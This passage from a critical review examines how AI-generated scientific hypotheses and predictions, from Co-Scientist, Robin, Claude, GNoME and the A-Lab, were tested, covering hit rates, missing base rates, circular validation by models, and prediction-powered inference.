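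Those percentages depend heavily on the second agent's judgment. For three of the ten papers, it rated the paper's own main choice invalid, and some conclusions failed only under a statistical test that the system itself had chosen as the right one. Gao and Xiao fixed these rules before computing any estimates, so the agents could not adjust them to get a particular answer. The rules could still be wrong. Miao and colleagues recruited reviewers with PhD-level training, who often disagreed about whether an analysis was defensible.

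## Laboratory tests of hypotheses proposed by AI systems

Reviewers can argue for years about how to analyse an old survey because no new evidence arrives, but researchers can test a hypothesis about a drug by putting the drug on living cells. Google, FutureHouse and Anthropic have all run experiments on ideas from their AI systems and published the results as signs that the systems can help make discoveries. Data leakage can't make a drug kill a cancer cell, but each of these experiments tested only a few ideas, usually ones that experts had picked, and hardly any included a comparison group to show how often ideas from another source would have worked.

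### Leukaemia drugs from Co-Scientist

Google has tested its hypothesis-generating system, Co-Scientist, on three medical problems. In the first, Gottweis and colleagues looked for new uses for existing drugs. Repurposing drugs this way saves time because doctors already know much about their safety. The team restricted the system to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, then concentrated on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

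Oncologists chose five drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked candidates: binimetinib, pacritinib, cerivastatin, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate. They favoured drugs that act on several disease processes and already had laboratory evidence relevant to leukaemia. The team tested the five on cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing indefinitely. They used four leukaemia lines and a non-leukaemia control, TK6. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin made leukaemia cells less viable.

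Binimetinib reached half its maximum effect at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in all but one of the leukaemia cell lines, while the control cells needed much higher concentrations. But in an earlier phase II trial (a mid-stage trial that looks for signs of benefit), the drug on its own had shown limited efficacy in heavily pretreated leukaemia patients whose cancer carried RAS mutations. A drug can evidently kill leukaemia cells in a dish at very low concentrations and still do little for patients.

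Gottweis and colleagues point out that Co-Scientist had proposed a different use, in previously untreated patients, whose cancer might respond differently. That distinction is fair, but when the team asked which patients binimetinib might suit, Co-Scientist identified frail, heavily pretreated ones, because the drug avoids a severe interaction that many leukaemia drugs have with common antifungal medicines. These patients resemble those in whom the trial had found little benefit.

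In a second round, the team asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against leukaemia and gave the system no expert feedback. Experts still made the final choice. They picked three drugs, of which one worked: KIRA6, which blocks a protein called IRE1α. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KIRA6 was 18 times as potent in one leukaemia line, KG-1a, as in the control cells. The other lines were less encouraging:

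| Cell line | Concentration of KIRA6 for half its effect |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nanomolar |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

KIRA6 stopped two of the four leukaemia lines only at about five and ten times the dose that stopped the control cells, so an effective dose would probably have harmed the control cells first. The other two drugs had little effect on MOLM-13, the line that responded least to KIRA6.

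The team also tested seven combinations of drugs that Co-Scientist had proposed. In MOLM-13 cells, most combinations had a larger effect than expected from the drugs' separate effects. In KG-1a cells, some drugs reinforced each other and others interfered with each other.

### Why three hits in five is hard to interpret

The hit rate is the share of tested candidates that show the predicted effect. Three of the five drugs showed it, but five are too few for a reliable estimate of the hit rate. If the five were a random sample, three hits would be compatible with a true hit rate anywhere between 15% and 95%.

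Even a precise hit rate would mean little without a base rate, which here is the share of drugs that would have worked if someone had chosen them without Co-Scientist. If 10% of the drugs an oncologist might sensibly try would inhibit leukaemia cells, someone choosing five of them at random would get three or more hits only 0.9% of the time, so Co-Scientist's result would be good evidence of skill. With a base rate of 40%, they would get three or more hits 32% of the time, and with 60%, they would do so 68% of the time.

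Gottweis and colleagues did not measure the base rate of hits, and it could be high. Many drugs harm cells at a large enough dose, and the oncologists had favoured drugs with some evidence behind them. When the team asked for drugs without such evidence, the hit rate was one in three. The drop might be real, but eight drugs are too few to tell. If four of the eight were going to work anyway, at least three of those four would have landed in the first round by chance half the time.

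Oncologists chose which five of the 30 candidates to test, so the three hits that Google published also don't show how many of the 30 would have worked. If only six would have worked (20%), the oncologists could have got this result by recognising three of them and picking two that failed. If 18 would have worked, picking five at random would also have given three hits on average. The first case would mostly reflect the oncologists' skill, and the second would reflect either Co-Scientist's skill or a test that was easy to pass. Testing the other 25 candidates would have shown which case was closer to the truth.

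Gottweis and colleagues say large-scale laboratory validation was infeasible because of its cost and difficulty. They describe the cell experiments as a check on whether the ideas were viable and say these could not replace proper preclinical and clinical studies. They do not regard the oncologists' role as a flaw in the test, because they designed Co-Scientist to work with experts.

Their paper also suggests that Co-Scientist could save time, whatever its hit rate. An expert clinician wrote the leukaemia prompt in less than an hour, and choosing candidates at the end took about three hours. The scientists involved said the same work would otherwise have taken days or weeks. That estimate rests on their impressions, but a system that saved that much time would be useful even if it only matched the oncologists' own choices.

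A proper comparison would need only about 42 drugs from each source to have an 80% chance of telling a hit rate of 60% from one of 30%, at the usual 5% false-positive rate. Comparing Co-Scientist's choices with drugs drawn at random from the 2,300 approved ones would show whether the system does better than chance. A laboratory deciding whether to buy the system would learn more by comparing its choices with those made without it by experts or specialised drug-matching software. The people handling the cells should not know which set a drug came from. Gottweis and colleagues considered blinding unnecessary because an automated reader takes the measurements, but in a comparison between sources, people could still treat the two sets differently.

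The paper does compare Co-Scientist with other systems, but only on paper. Experts ranked hypotheses from Co-Scientist and three general-purpose language models on 11 research problems, without knowing which system had produced which. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36. Since the average rank in a contest of four is always 2.5, its lead was small, and Gottweis and colleagues caution that the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions. (Co-Scientist's ratings of its own ideas were more favourable, but those are a model's opinion of a model's output.)

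### Liver fibrosis and one scientist's picks

One study of liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage, included ideas from a person. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested drugs on organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells, which scar when exposed to a signalling protein called TGFβ.

Researchers asked Co-Scientist how changes in the control of gene activity might contribute to scarring, and it suggested blocking three types of protein: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. For comparison, one of the researchers, Gary Peltz, reviewed the literature and chose two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4. Blocking HDACs or BRD4 prevented scarring without poisoning the tissue. The drug against DNMT1 failed and was toxic, and blocking Peltz's targets did not reduce scarring.

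Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked, and neither of the scientist's two did. If two of the five targets would have worked regardless of who suggested them, there was a 30% chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three. Co-Scientist's record looks better when counted by drug, with four successes out of five, but three of the four successful drugs block the same protein.

There is some evidence that success in these organoids is uncommon. Guan and colleagues tested 25 drugs and, besides those Co-Scientist suggested, single out three that reduced scarring, all already known to work. If most drugs fail this test, Co-Scientist's two successes out of three are more impressive than they would be if most passed. But the 25 drugs were not chosen at random, so they give only a rough idea of the base rate.

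Peltz also chose carefully. Drugs that block EZH2 had reduced liver fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment, so either the mice were a poor guide to human tissue or the organoids missed a real effect. Guan and colleagues distrust animal models of fibrosis because species may scar by different mechanisms. But if the organoids missed a real effect, the comparison was unfair to Peltz's picks.

The team added each drug at the same time as the protein that causes scarring. The experiment therefore tested whether a drug prevents scars from forming, but patients usually already have scars when they see a doctor. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is an approved cancer treatment, which would shorten the path to a trial. According to Guan and colleagues, many other drugs for fibrosis looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in patients.

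### An answer the laboratory already had

Google's third test involved stretches of DNA (cf-PICIs) that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Researchers at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had come to exist in many species. They had already worked out, but not published, that cf-PICIs combine with the tails of various phages (viruses that infect bacteria), which lets them enter a wider range of hosts. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with different phage tails to widen their range of hosts.

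Unlike many demonstrations, this test could have clearly failed, and nobody could adjust the answer to suit the system. Gottweis and colleagues also say that Co-Scientist received only minimal background. The test's difficulty is harder to judge. Co-Scientist searches the scientific literature, so the match is less surprising the more closely earlier publications on cf-PICIs pointed towards phage tails. The researchers also chose a question that they knew had an answer, and one that fitted in a sentence. In ordinary research, a system may spend its two days on a badly posed question.

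A single match doesn't show how often the system is right. A laboratory with twenty unpublished results could ask the system about each one, then count how often its list included the correct answer and how often that answer came first.

The researchers made the discovery themselves before Co-Scientist reached the same conclusion, but later accounts have reversed this order. *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing*, a review article, describes the tail hypothesis as one that Co-Scientist generated and experiments then validated, revealing a previously unknown route of gene transfer.

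### Robin and macular degeneration

FutureHouse's Robin went further by also analysing the experimental results and using them to suggest the next experiments. Its subject was dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. In this disease, a layer of cells at the back of the eye becomes worse at phagocytosis (swallowing and clearing away debris).

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system of the same name that drew on about 550 papers, proposed looking for drugs that boost phagocytosis, suggested a laboratory test and ranked 30 existing drugs. The team tested the top five, and one of them, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. Y-27632 blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

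Accounts differ on how many drugs the team tested. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, FutureHouse's own announcement (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives ten in the first round instead of five. The preprint's list of doses contains 20 treatments, which fits two rounds of ten, so it is unclear whether ripasudil was the best of 15 or the best of 20. If 20 is right, a hit rate calculated from 15 would be too high.

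The size of the effect is also in doubt. In Robin's analysis, ripasudil raised phagocytosis to 7.5 times the level in untreated comparison cells. A human scientist who analysed the same data got 1.75 times. According to the preprint, the two analyses followed similar steps, and the one extra step in the human version, subtracting background light, made little difference. The preprint reports both figures but does not explain the gap. A trade report by Clinical Laboratory International states that human analysts confirmed Robin's conclusions, which is true of the direction of the effect but not of its size.

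It is also unclear whether ripasudil is better than Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues used the highest dose they found for each drug in published studies, so the cells received 100 micromolar ripasudil but only 20 micromolar Y-27632. They acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

The experiment also did not closely reproduce the disease. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, which they clear away in the retina, but the team used fluorescent particles made from *E. coli* bacteria because these were easier to get. The test used one standard cell line and lasted about four hours, whereas macular degeneration develops over years.

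The version that *Nature* published in 2026 added tests in retinal cells taken directly from human donors, which strengthens the result. In an update to their announcement, Rodriques and colleagues highlight a different drug from the preprint's list of treatments, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily clock. It may be the more original proposal, since the team knows of nobody who had suggested this mechanism before. But no one has given KL001 to a person, so it would need safety testing from the beginning, which repurposing was mainly meant to avoid.

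Outsiders questioned how original the ripasudil idea was. Researchers had already proposed ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, and one of the papers Robin read reported that Y-27632 helped weakly performing human retinal cells clear debris. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful (quoted in Tran, *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*). The FutureHouse team replied that, as far as it knew, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form, and that finding the idea without its agents would have been very difficult. It conceded that the idea was not a bold leap like those the best game-playing programs have made.

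The preprint's better defence is that useful connections often sit in the literature for years before anyone acts on them. For example, researchers understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib works by 2010, but took another ten years to find that the same mechanism can protect hearing. A system that shortened such delays would be valuable even if every idea looked obvious afterwards. To show that Robin does this, FutureHouse would need to count how many of Robin's "obvious" ideas turn out to be right.

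Rodriques and colleagues describe the study's intellectual framework as "entirely AI-driven", but people chose how many drugs to test, replaced the material that the cells had to swallow, and wrote detailed instructions for the data analysis, including a recommended statistical test. Ghareeb and colleagues say the analysis agent depends heavily on such expert-written prompts.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

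On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result of the company's new biology laboratory. Anthropic said its Claude agents had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News, the scientists asked the agents to search a huge collection of genetic sequences for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent reported a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

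Anthropic's biologists then examined the system in the laboratory, but they don't yet know what it does. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic bases its claim of novelty on the repeating sequences and an additional protein of unknown function. The work has not been peer reviewed. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary, and noted that they did not demonstrate gene editing.

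In the leukaemia and eye studies, the AI system predicted a drug's effect, and the experiment could prove the prediction wrong. The enzyme report mainly describes a pattern the agents found. Other scientists can check the pattern by searching the same kind of database, but no hit rate can be calculated until someone predicts what the enzyme system does and tests the prediction.

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had identified the repeating sequences and the extra protein more than a year earlier but had not published. They had also used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, sharing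 key findings with it in the process.

Mestre said information from his group might have reached the model during training. He told Scripps News that the search may instead have relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He considers the second explanation more plausible and says he can't show that Anthropic took his work.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. The first statement is consistent with Mestre's account, because his findings were unpublished. If accurate, the other two contradict his first explanation but not his second. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that the lead author used to work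 in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Anthropic's report did not include the exact prompts. Publishing them with the agents' logs would show how much direction the agents received.

The answer also affects how confident others should be that the system is real. If the Copenhagen group and Anthropic's agents found it separately, they have in effect replicated each other, and Mestre's claim makes the finding more credible but less new. If his unpublished work reached the model, the two findings count as one.

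### Protein designs tested by outside laboratories

Another Anthropic project from 2026 came closer to a fair test. Claude designed protein binders, which are proteins made to attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, and Anthropic compared them with the work of human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude beat the experts on some of the designs. The results have not had outside peer review, and Anthropic was reporting on its own models.

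Anthropic's study of protein binders designed by Claude had outside testing and a human comparison, which most of the other studies lack, but the comparison doesn't show what produced the good designs. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Claude had a protocol of roughly 16,000 words, established design programs such as RFdiffusion, and up to 12,500 hours of computing on advanced chips. A person with the same protocol, programs and computing time might do as well. A third group of designs, made by the software without a language model directing it, would help separate Claude's contribution from that of its tools.

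### The cases side by side

Each row below gives the number of ideas that were tested and whether they were compared with anything. Control and untreated cells are not listed as comparisons, because they show whether a drug has an effect, not whether the AI system chose it well.

| Case | Ideas proposed and tested | Who chose what to test | Result | Comparison with other sources of ideas | Who ran or repeated the test |
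|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, first round | 30 top-ranked drugs, 5 tested | Oncologists | 3 active in cell lines | None | The study's own team, in triplicate |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, second round | Ranked list, 3 tested | Experts | 1 active, mainly in one line | None | The study's own team, in triplicate |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 3 targets tested | Experts, from top-ranked ideas | 2 active in organoids | 2 targets chosen by one scientist, both inactive | The study's own team, in several batches |
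| Co-Scientist, gene transfer | 1 top-ranked hypothesis | Co-Scientist's ranking | Matched an unpublished finding | None | The laboratory had its answer already |
| Robin, macular degeneration | 30 drugs in the first round; 15 or 20 treatments tested in all | FutureHouse's team, using Robin's ranking in the first round | Ripasudil and KL001 highlighted | None | The study's own team; a person reanalysed the data |
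| Claude, enzyme system | 3,500 enzymes, 20 shortlisted, 1 reported | Agents, then Anthropic's scientists | Pattern found, function unknown | None | Anthropic; a Copenhagen group says it found the system earlier |
| Claude, protein binders | Several designs | Not comparable | Some beat the experts' designs | Human experts | Two outside laboratories |

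## When a model's output is used in place of a measurement

The tests of Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs covered only eight candidates, but nothing Co-Scientist had written could change how the cells responded. Many AI-produced claims never face a test like that, because measuring is slow and asking another model costs almost nothing. Circular validation means checking a model's claim against the output of that model, or of one built on the same data, instead of against a measurement. It happens in several ways:

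- A model scores its own work, or a sibling does (a model from the same company, or one trained on much the same data).
- A database stores predictions next to measurements, and later researchers use the predictions as if someone had measured them.
- Researchers treat a simulation as an experiment, although it makes the same simplifications as the model it is supposed to check.
- A language model stands in for people, for example by labelling texts that trained readers would have labelled, or by answering a survey as a thousand imaginary voters.

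### What GNoME predicted

Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, announced that GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, had found 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable. Their stability was calculated using density functional theory (DFT), which estimates a crystal's energy from the behaviour of its electrons. Chemists compare that energy with those of the other compounds the same elements can form. If no mixture of those compounds would have a lower energy, the crystal lies on the convex hull and should not break down into them.

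GNoME's neural networks learned to predict energies calculated with density functional theory (DFT), and DFT calculations then checked the promising candidates. Those checks could reveal errors in the networks' predictions of DFT energies, but not cases where DFT itself is wrong about real crystals.

DFT calculations of this kind are often wrong about disorder. They assign one element to each site in the crystal, because they cannot represent a site shared between two elements, and they describe the crystal at absolute zero. In a hot furnace, atoms of two similar metals tend to swap places at random. The resulting powder is then a disordered version of the predicted crystal, and often a material chemists already know.

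Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found this problem throughout GNoME's list. One entry puts terbium and samarium on separate sites, although the two have the same charge and nearly the same size. If the two metals were mixed, the compound would have the structure of a known lanthanum compound. Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random from the 384,870 in the stable list and matched every one to a known structure, usually a more symmetrical one.

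Finding ten familiar structures out of ten is compatible with a true share as low as 69%, so the list could still contain many unfamiliar ones, and Cheetham and Seshadri expected to find some. A familiar structure can also hold a new combination of elements. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compares 5,000 GNoME entries with compounds that laboratories have reported since 1980. Only 3.6% of the entries have the same set of elements as a reported compound, but 76.8% have the same pattern of proportions as one, such as one atom each of three elements. The 5,000 were a curated selection, so these figures may not hold for the other GNoME entries.

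New combinations are easy to produce when the elements are nearly interchangeable. There are 455 ways to choose three elements from the 14 rare earths and yttrium, so one known structure that accepts them could yield hundreds of new formulas from which chemists would learn little. About 11% of the compounds on the stable list contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which few laboratories could use. Cheetham and Seshadri concluded that GNoME had produced a list of "proposed compounds", though they considered the overall compositions credible.

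The best evidence for GNoME's predictions comes from laboratories. Aykol (2024), in slides from Google DeepMind, counted 736 predicted structures that researchers had already made. The count shows that some predictions are right, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many others chemists tried and failed to make.

A second model's agreement with a prediction is weaker evidence than a measurement. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) presents a model that predicts which structures chemists could make. The model classed 55,619 of GNoME's four-element structures as synthesizable, while a comparison of all GNoME structures with measured crystals found 17 that laboratories had recently made. The model cannot handle disordered compounds, a limitation it shares with the GNoME predictions it was used to check.

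### How a robotic laboratory identified its powders

Researchers at Berkeley built a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, to make predicted compounds quickly. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The researchers took the targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and checked them against Google DeepMind's database. Both databases rely on DFT calculations, so agreement between them provides little evidence about disorder.

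The robots mixed and heated powders, ground the product and put it in an X-ray machine. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays most strongly at particular angles, which produces a pattern of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend mainly on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend mainly on which elements are at which positions in the crystal. Software then had to identify which compounds could have produced the pattern.

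For each target, the team trained a neural network on 200 simulated patterns per candidate structure. Most candidates were measured structures from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of known crystals. The team simulated the target's pattern from its computed structure, with a correction for known errors in the calculated size. They then used a hundred versions of the network, each with half its connections switched off at random, to identify what the powder contained. The share of versions that gave the same answer was the confidence score.

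A second program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern an assumed structure would give and adjusts details such as atomic spacing until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. If the target appeared to make up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab stopped looking for a better recipe. When the automatic fit was poor, people analysed the pattern, and could still record a success after replacing the predicted structure with a disordered version.

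The X-ray pattern was a real measurement, so this case is subtler than checking a model against its own output. The prediction influenced how the pattern was interpreted, because the network could choose only among structures in its training set, which included the predicted structure whose existence was in question. All hundred versions of the network had learned from the same examples, so their agreement could not show that the correct structure was missing from the set.

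### The objections and the correction

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They found at least one error, and sometimes several, in 35 of the 36 syntheses that the A-Lab paper classed as full successes. The original count of 41 also included samples in which the target made up less than half of the material.

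| Error | Syntheses affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that atoms are ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

One example is Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel. The predicted crystal has the two metals on separate sites, which would produce an additional peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has no such peak. Chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the width of the mixture's repeating unit changes steadily with its composition. That width is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A random mixture with three magnesium atoms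 for every nickel atom should therefore measure 0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172, or about 4.203, which is the value in the structure file that the A-Lab team published.

For some targets, X-rays could hardly have shown whether the predicted structure had formed. The ordered and disordered versions of one compound of lead, tin and antimony have almost identical X-ray patterns, because tin and antimony differ by a single electron. The disordered version had been known since the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material must show that known compounds can't explain the pattern, because several structures may fit it as well as the predicted one does.

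They lacked the original data for their own analysis, so they reconstructed the patterns from published graphs, and they say their fits are not definitive.

In the published reply, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, acknowledged that readers could misunderstand their claim of novelty. They had meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, call a training-data leak. After refitting the remaining patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called four inconclusive. (These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues had examined.)

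According to the corrected paper, a satisfactory fit requires the target for each of the 36. But the paper counts partly disordered versions as the target, and Leeman and colleagues would call most of those known materials. The two teams therefore agree more than their totals suggest. The A-Lab often made roughly the intended compound, and few if any of its products were new to chemists. The teams still disagree about how many patterns were clear enough to identify anything. Reviewers assessed the new fits, but the team that made the original claim did the fitting.

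### What happened when chemists made other predictions

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the elements together with an electric arc. They chose compounds that three public databases list as stable or nearly stable, and fitted both ordered and disordered models to the X-ray patterns.

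Ten of the 34 came out as disordered versions of the predicted crystal, and another 11 separated into other compounds. Only three (9%, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 24%) formed a predicted ordered structure and were new to science. This count is slightly generous because the team accepted a match with any of the databases. One of the three, GdPt₂Ge, formed the structure that one database predicts, but not the one listed in the database the team picked it from. However, a compound that does not form in an arc furnace might form by a slower method.

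Predictions can succeed much more often in some areas. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, another group made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a family that chemists understand well. A third group, working on sulfides and selenides, made none of 15.

Database labels also caused errors. The Materials Project marks a compound as "theoretical" if it isn't in the ICSD, and the A-Lab team used that mark to select its targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that one of their compounds, YSnCu, was marked theoretical although it was in the ICSD. Only a more thorough literature search turned up earlier reports of three of their successful syntheses. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports that chemists made seven of 16 targets, then learned that the database had wrongly marked three of the seven as theoretical. An AI agent that trusted this label would report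 old compounds as discoveries, and a second agent using the same database would confirm the claims.

### Hypotheses ranked by the system that wrote them

Co-Scientist's tournament contains no measurement at all. Its chess-style ratings are known as Elo ratings. In chess, the expected share of wins for a player rated $R_A$ against one rated $R_B$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A 200-point lead in Elo rating corresponds to winning 76% of the time. Chess ratings are based on the results of games, whereas Co-Scientist's are based on how often a model preferred one text to another.

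Gottweis and colleagues divided the hypotheses for 203 research goals into ten groups, according to when Co-Scientist had produced them. The ratings rose from the earliest group to the latest, and the team took this as a sign that more computing improves the hypotheses. The rise shows that the judge favoured the later hypotheses, but these may have been tailored to its preferences, because the system looks for patterns in wins and losses and passes them to the agents that write and revise hypotheses. If the judge favoured detailed mechanisms, for instance, hypotheses would become more detailed and their ratings would rise, even if they were no more likely to be true. Gottweis and colleagues say the system does not optimise the rating directly, but this indirect feedback could have the same effect.

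Seven biomedical experts also supplied 15 difficult research goals and their own best guesses at a solution. Co-Scientist eventually achieved a higher Elo rating than both the guesses and several other AI models. Four language models acting as separate judges all preferred Co-Scientist's answers to those of the other AI models. Two of the judges came from Google, whose Gemini model Co-Scientist runs on, and two came from OpenAI, so a bias towards Google's models can't explain the whole result. A bias shared by language models in general could explain it, and these models do share many of their mistakes.

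The experts then judged four AI systems on 11 of the goals. They gave Co-Scientist its slim lead in the rankings and scored it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, barely above the middle of the scale. They did not rank their own guesses, so the claim that Co-Scientist surpassed human experts depends entirely on judgments made by language models.

Gottweis and colleagues describe the experts' scores as subjective assessments, not ground truth (the measured or proven answer). They also note that the experts' preferences appeared to agree with the Elo ratings. But with only four systems, two unrelated rankings would put the same one first a quarter of the time.

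Google could check whether high ratings predict laboratory success by testing hypotheses from the top, middle and bottom of one ranking. If they do, the hit rate should fall steadily towards the bottom. The leukaemia experiments can't show this, because the oncologists chose their first five drugs from the top 30.

### When the conclusion depends on the model that labels the text

Social scientists also use language models to label large collections of text, for example to mark which newspaper articles are hostile to immigrants, and then use the labels as data in a statistical analysis. Even a fairly accurate model can reverse the conclusion if it makes more mistakes on one of the groups that the researcher is comparing.

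Suppose a tabloid and a broadsheet each publish 10,000 articles on immigration, and trained readers would call 30% of each newspaper's articles hostile. Model A often mistakes the tabloid's slang for hostility and misses the broadsheet's politer insults. Model B misses the tabloid's sarcasm and misreads some of the broadsheet's quotations.

| Labels from | Tabloid, hostile | Broadsheet, hostile | Difference | Labels that match the readers' |
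|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers | 30% | 30% | none | – |
| Model A | 40% | 25% | 15 points | 86.5% |
| Model B | 22% | 35% | −13 points | 87.5% |

One researcher would conclude that the tabloid is more hostile and another that the broadsheet is. With so many articles, chance alone would rarely produce a difference above 1.3 points, so both results would look highly statistically significant. Labelling more articles would narrow the margin of error but would not correct a wrong answer.

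Something similar happens when a model takes the place of human subjects. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. A thousand answers from one language model have a similar margin, but it describes how much the model's answers vary, not how far they are from what people think. The choice of model can also matter a great deal. When agents reanalysed the immigration survey, assigned beliefs swayed those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not those running on two newer models. Anyone using such agents to study how politics influences researchers would have reached different conclusions depending on which model they used.

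### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers don't have to give up cheap labels to solve this problem. They can measure a small random sample properly, find out how far the model is off on average, and subtract that error from the model's result for the whole collection. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If the model $f$ labels $N$ cases $\tilde X_i$ that nobody has measured, and people measure the true answers $Y_j$ for $n$ other cases $X_j$, the estimated average is

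$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j - f(X_j)\bigr).$$

The first term is the average of the model's outputs. The second is the average, over the measured cases, of the true value minus the model's output. The model's bias cancels when the two terms are added, so the estimate is right on average even if the model is bad.

In the newspaper example, suppose trained readers label 500 more articles from each newspaper, chosen at random, and Model A labels the same articles. In the tabloid, it wrongly marks 65 articles as hostile and misses 15 that are. The correction is (15 − 65)/500, or −10 points, which lowers the tabloid's figure from 40% to 30%. In the broadsheet, it wrongly marks 15 and misses 40, so the correction is +5 points, which raises the figure from 25% to 30% and removes the difference between the newspapers. Correcting Model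 B's results would also give 30% for both newspapers if its errors in the sample were typical.

The standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}},$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the model's labels and $\sigma_{Y-f}^2$ the variance of its errors. Since $N$ is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the errors. For the difference between the newspapers, the 95% margin is 4.6 points, compared with 5.7 points for the readers' 1,000 labels alone. Using Model A is therefore worth about as much as having the readers label half as many articles again, which is helpful but far from the precision that 20,000 labels seem to promise. If the model disagreed with the readers on only 2% of articles, the margin would fall to about 2.2 points.

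A very poor model can make the margin wider than it would be with the readers' labels alone. Researchers can avoid this by multiplying the model's output by a weight between 0 and 1 in both terms. With a weight of 0, the model has no effect.

The method fails if the measured cases do not represent the rest. If the readers had checked only broadsheet articles and applied the +5 correction to both newspapers, the tabloid's figure would have gone from 40% to 45%, further from the truth. Chemists could make the same mistake by measuring DFT's reliability in the family where 15 of 16 predictions worked, then applying the result to sulfides. Google could not use the oncologists' hand-picked leukaemia drugs to correct Co-Scientist's other ratings either. Unequal sampling is acceptable if researchers know each case's chance of selection and weight the cases accordingly, but they cannot calculate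 that chance when an expert chooses cases on a hunch.

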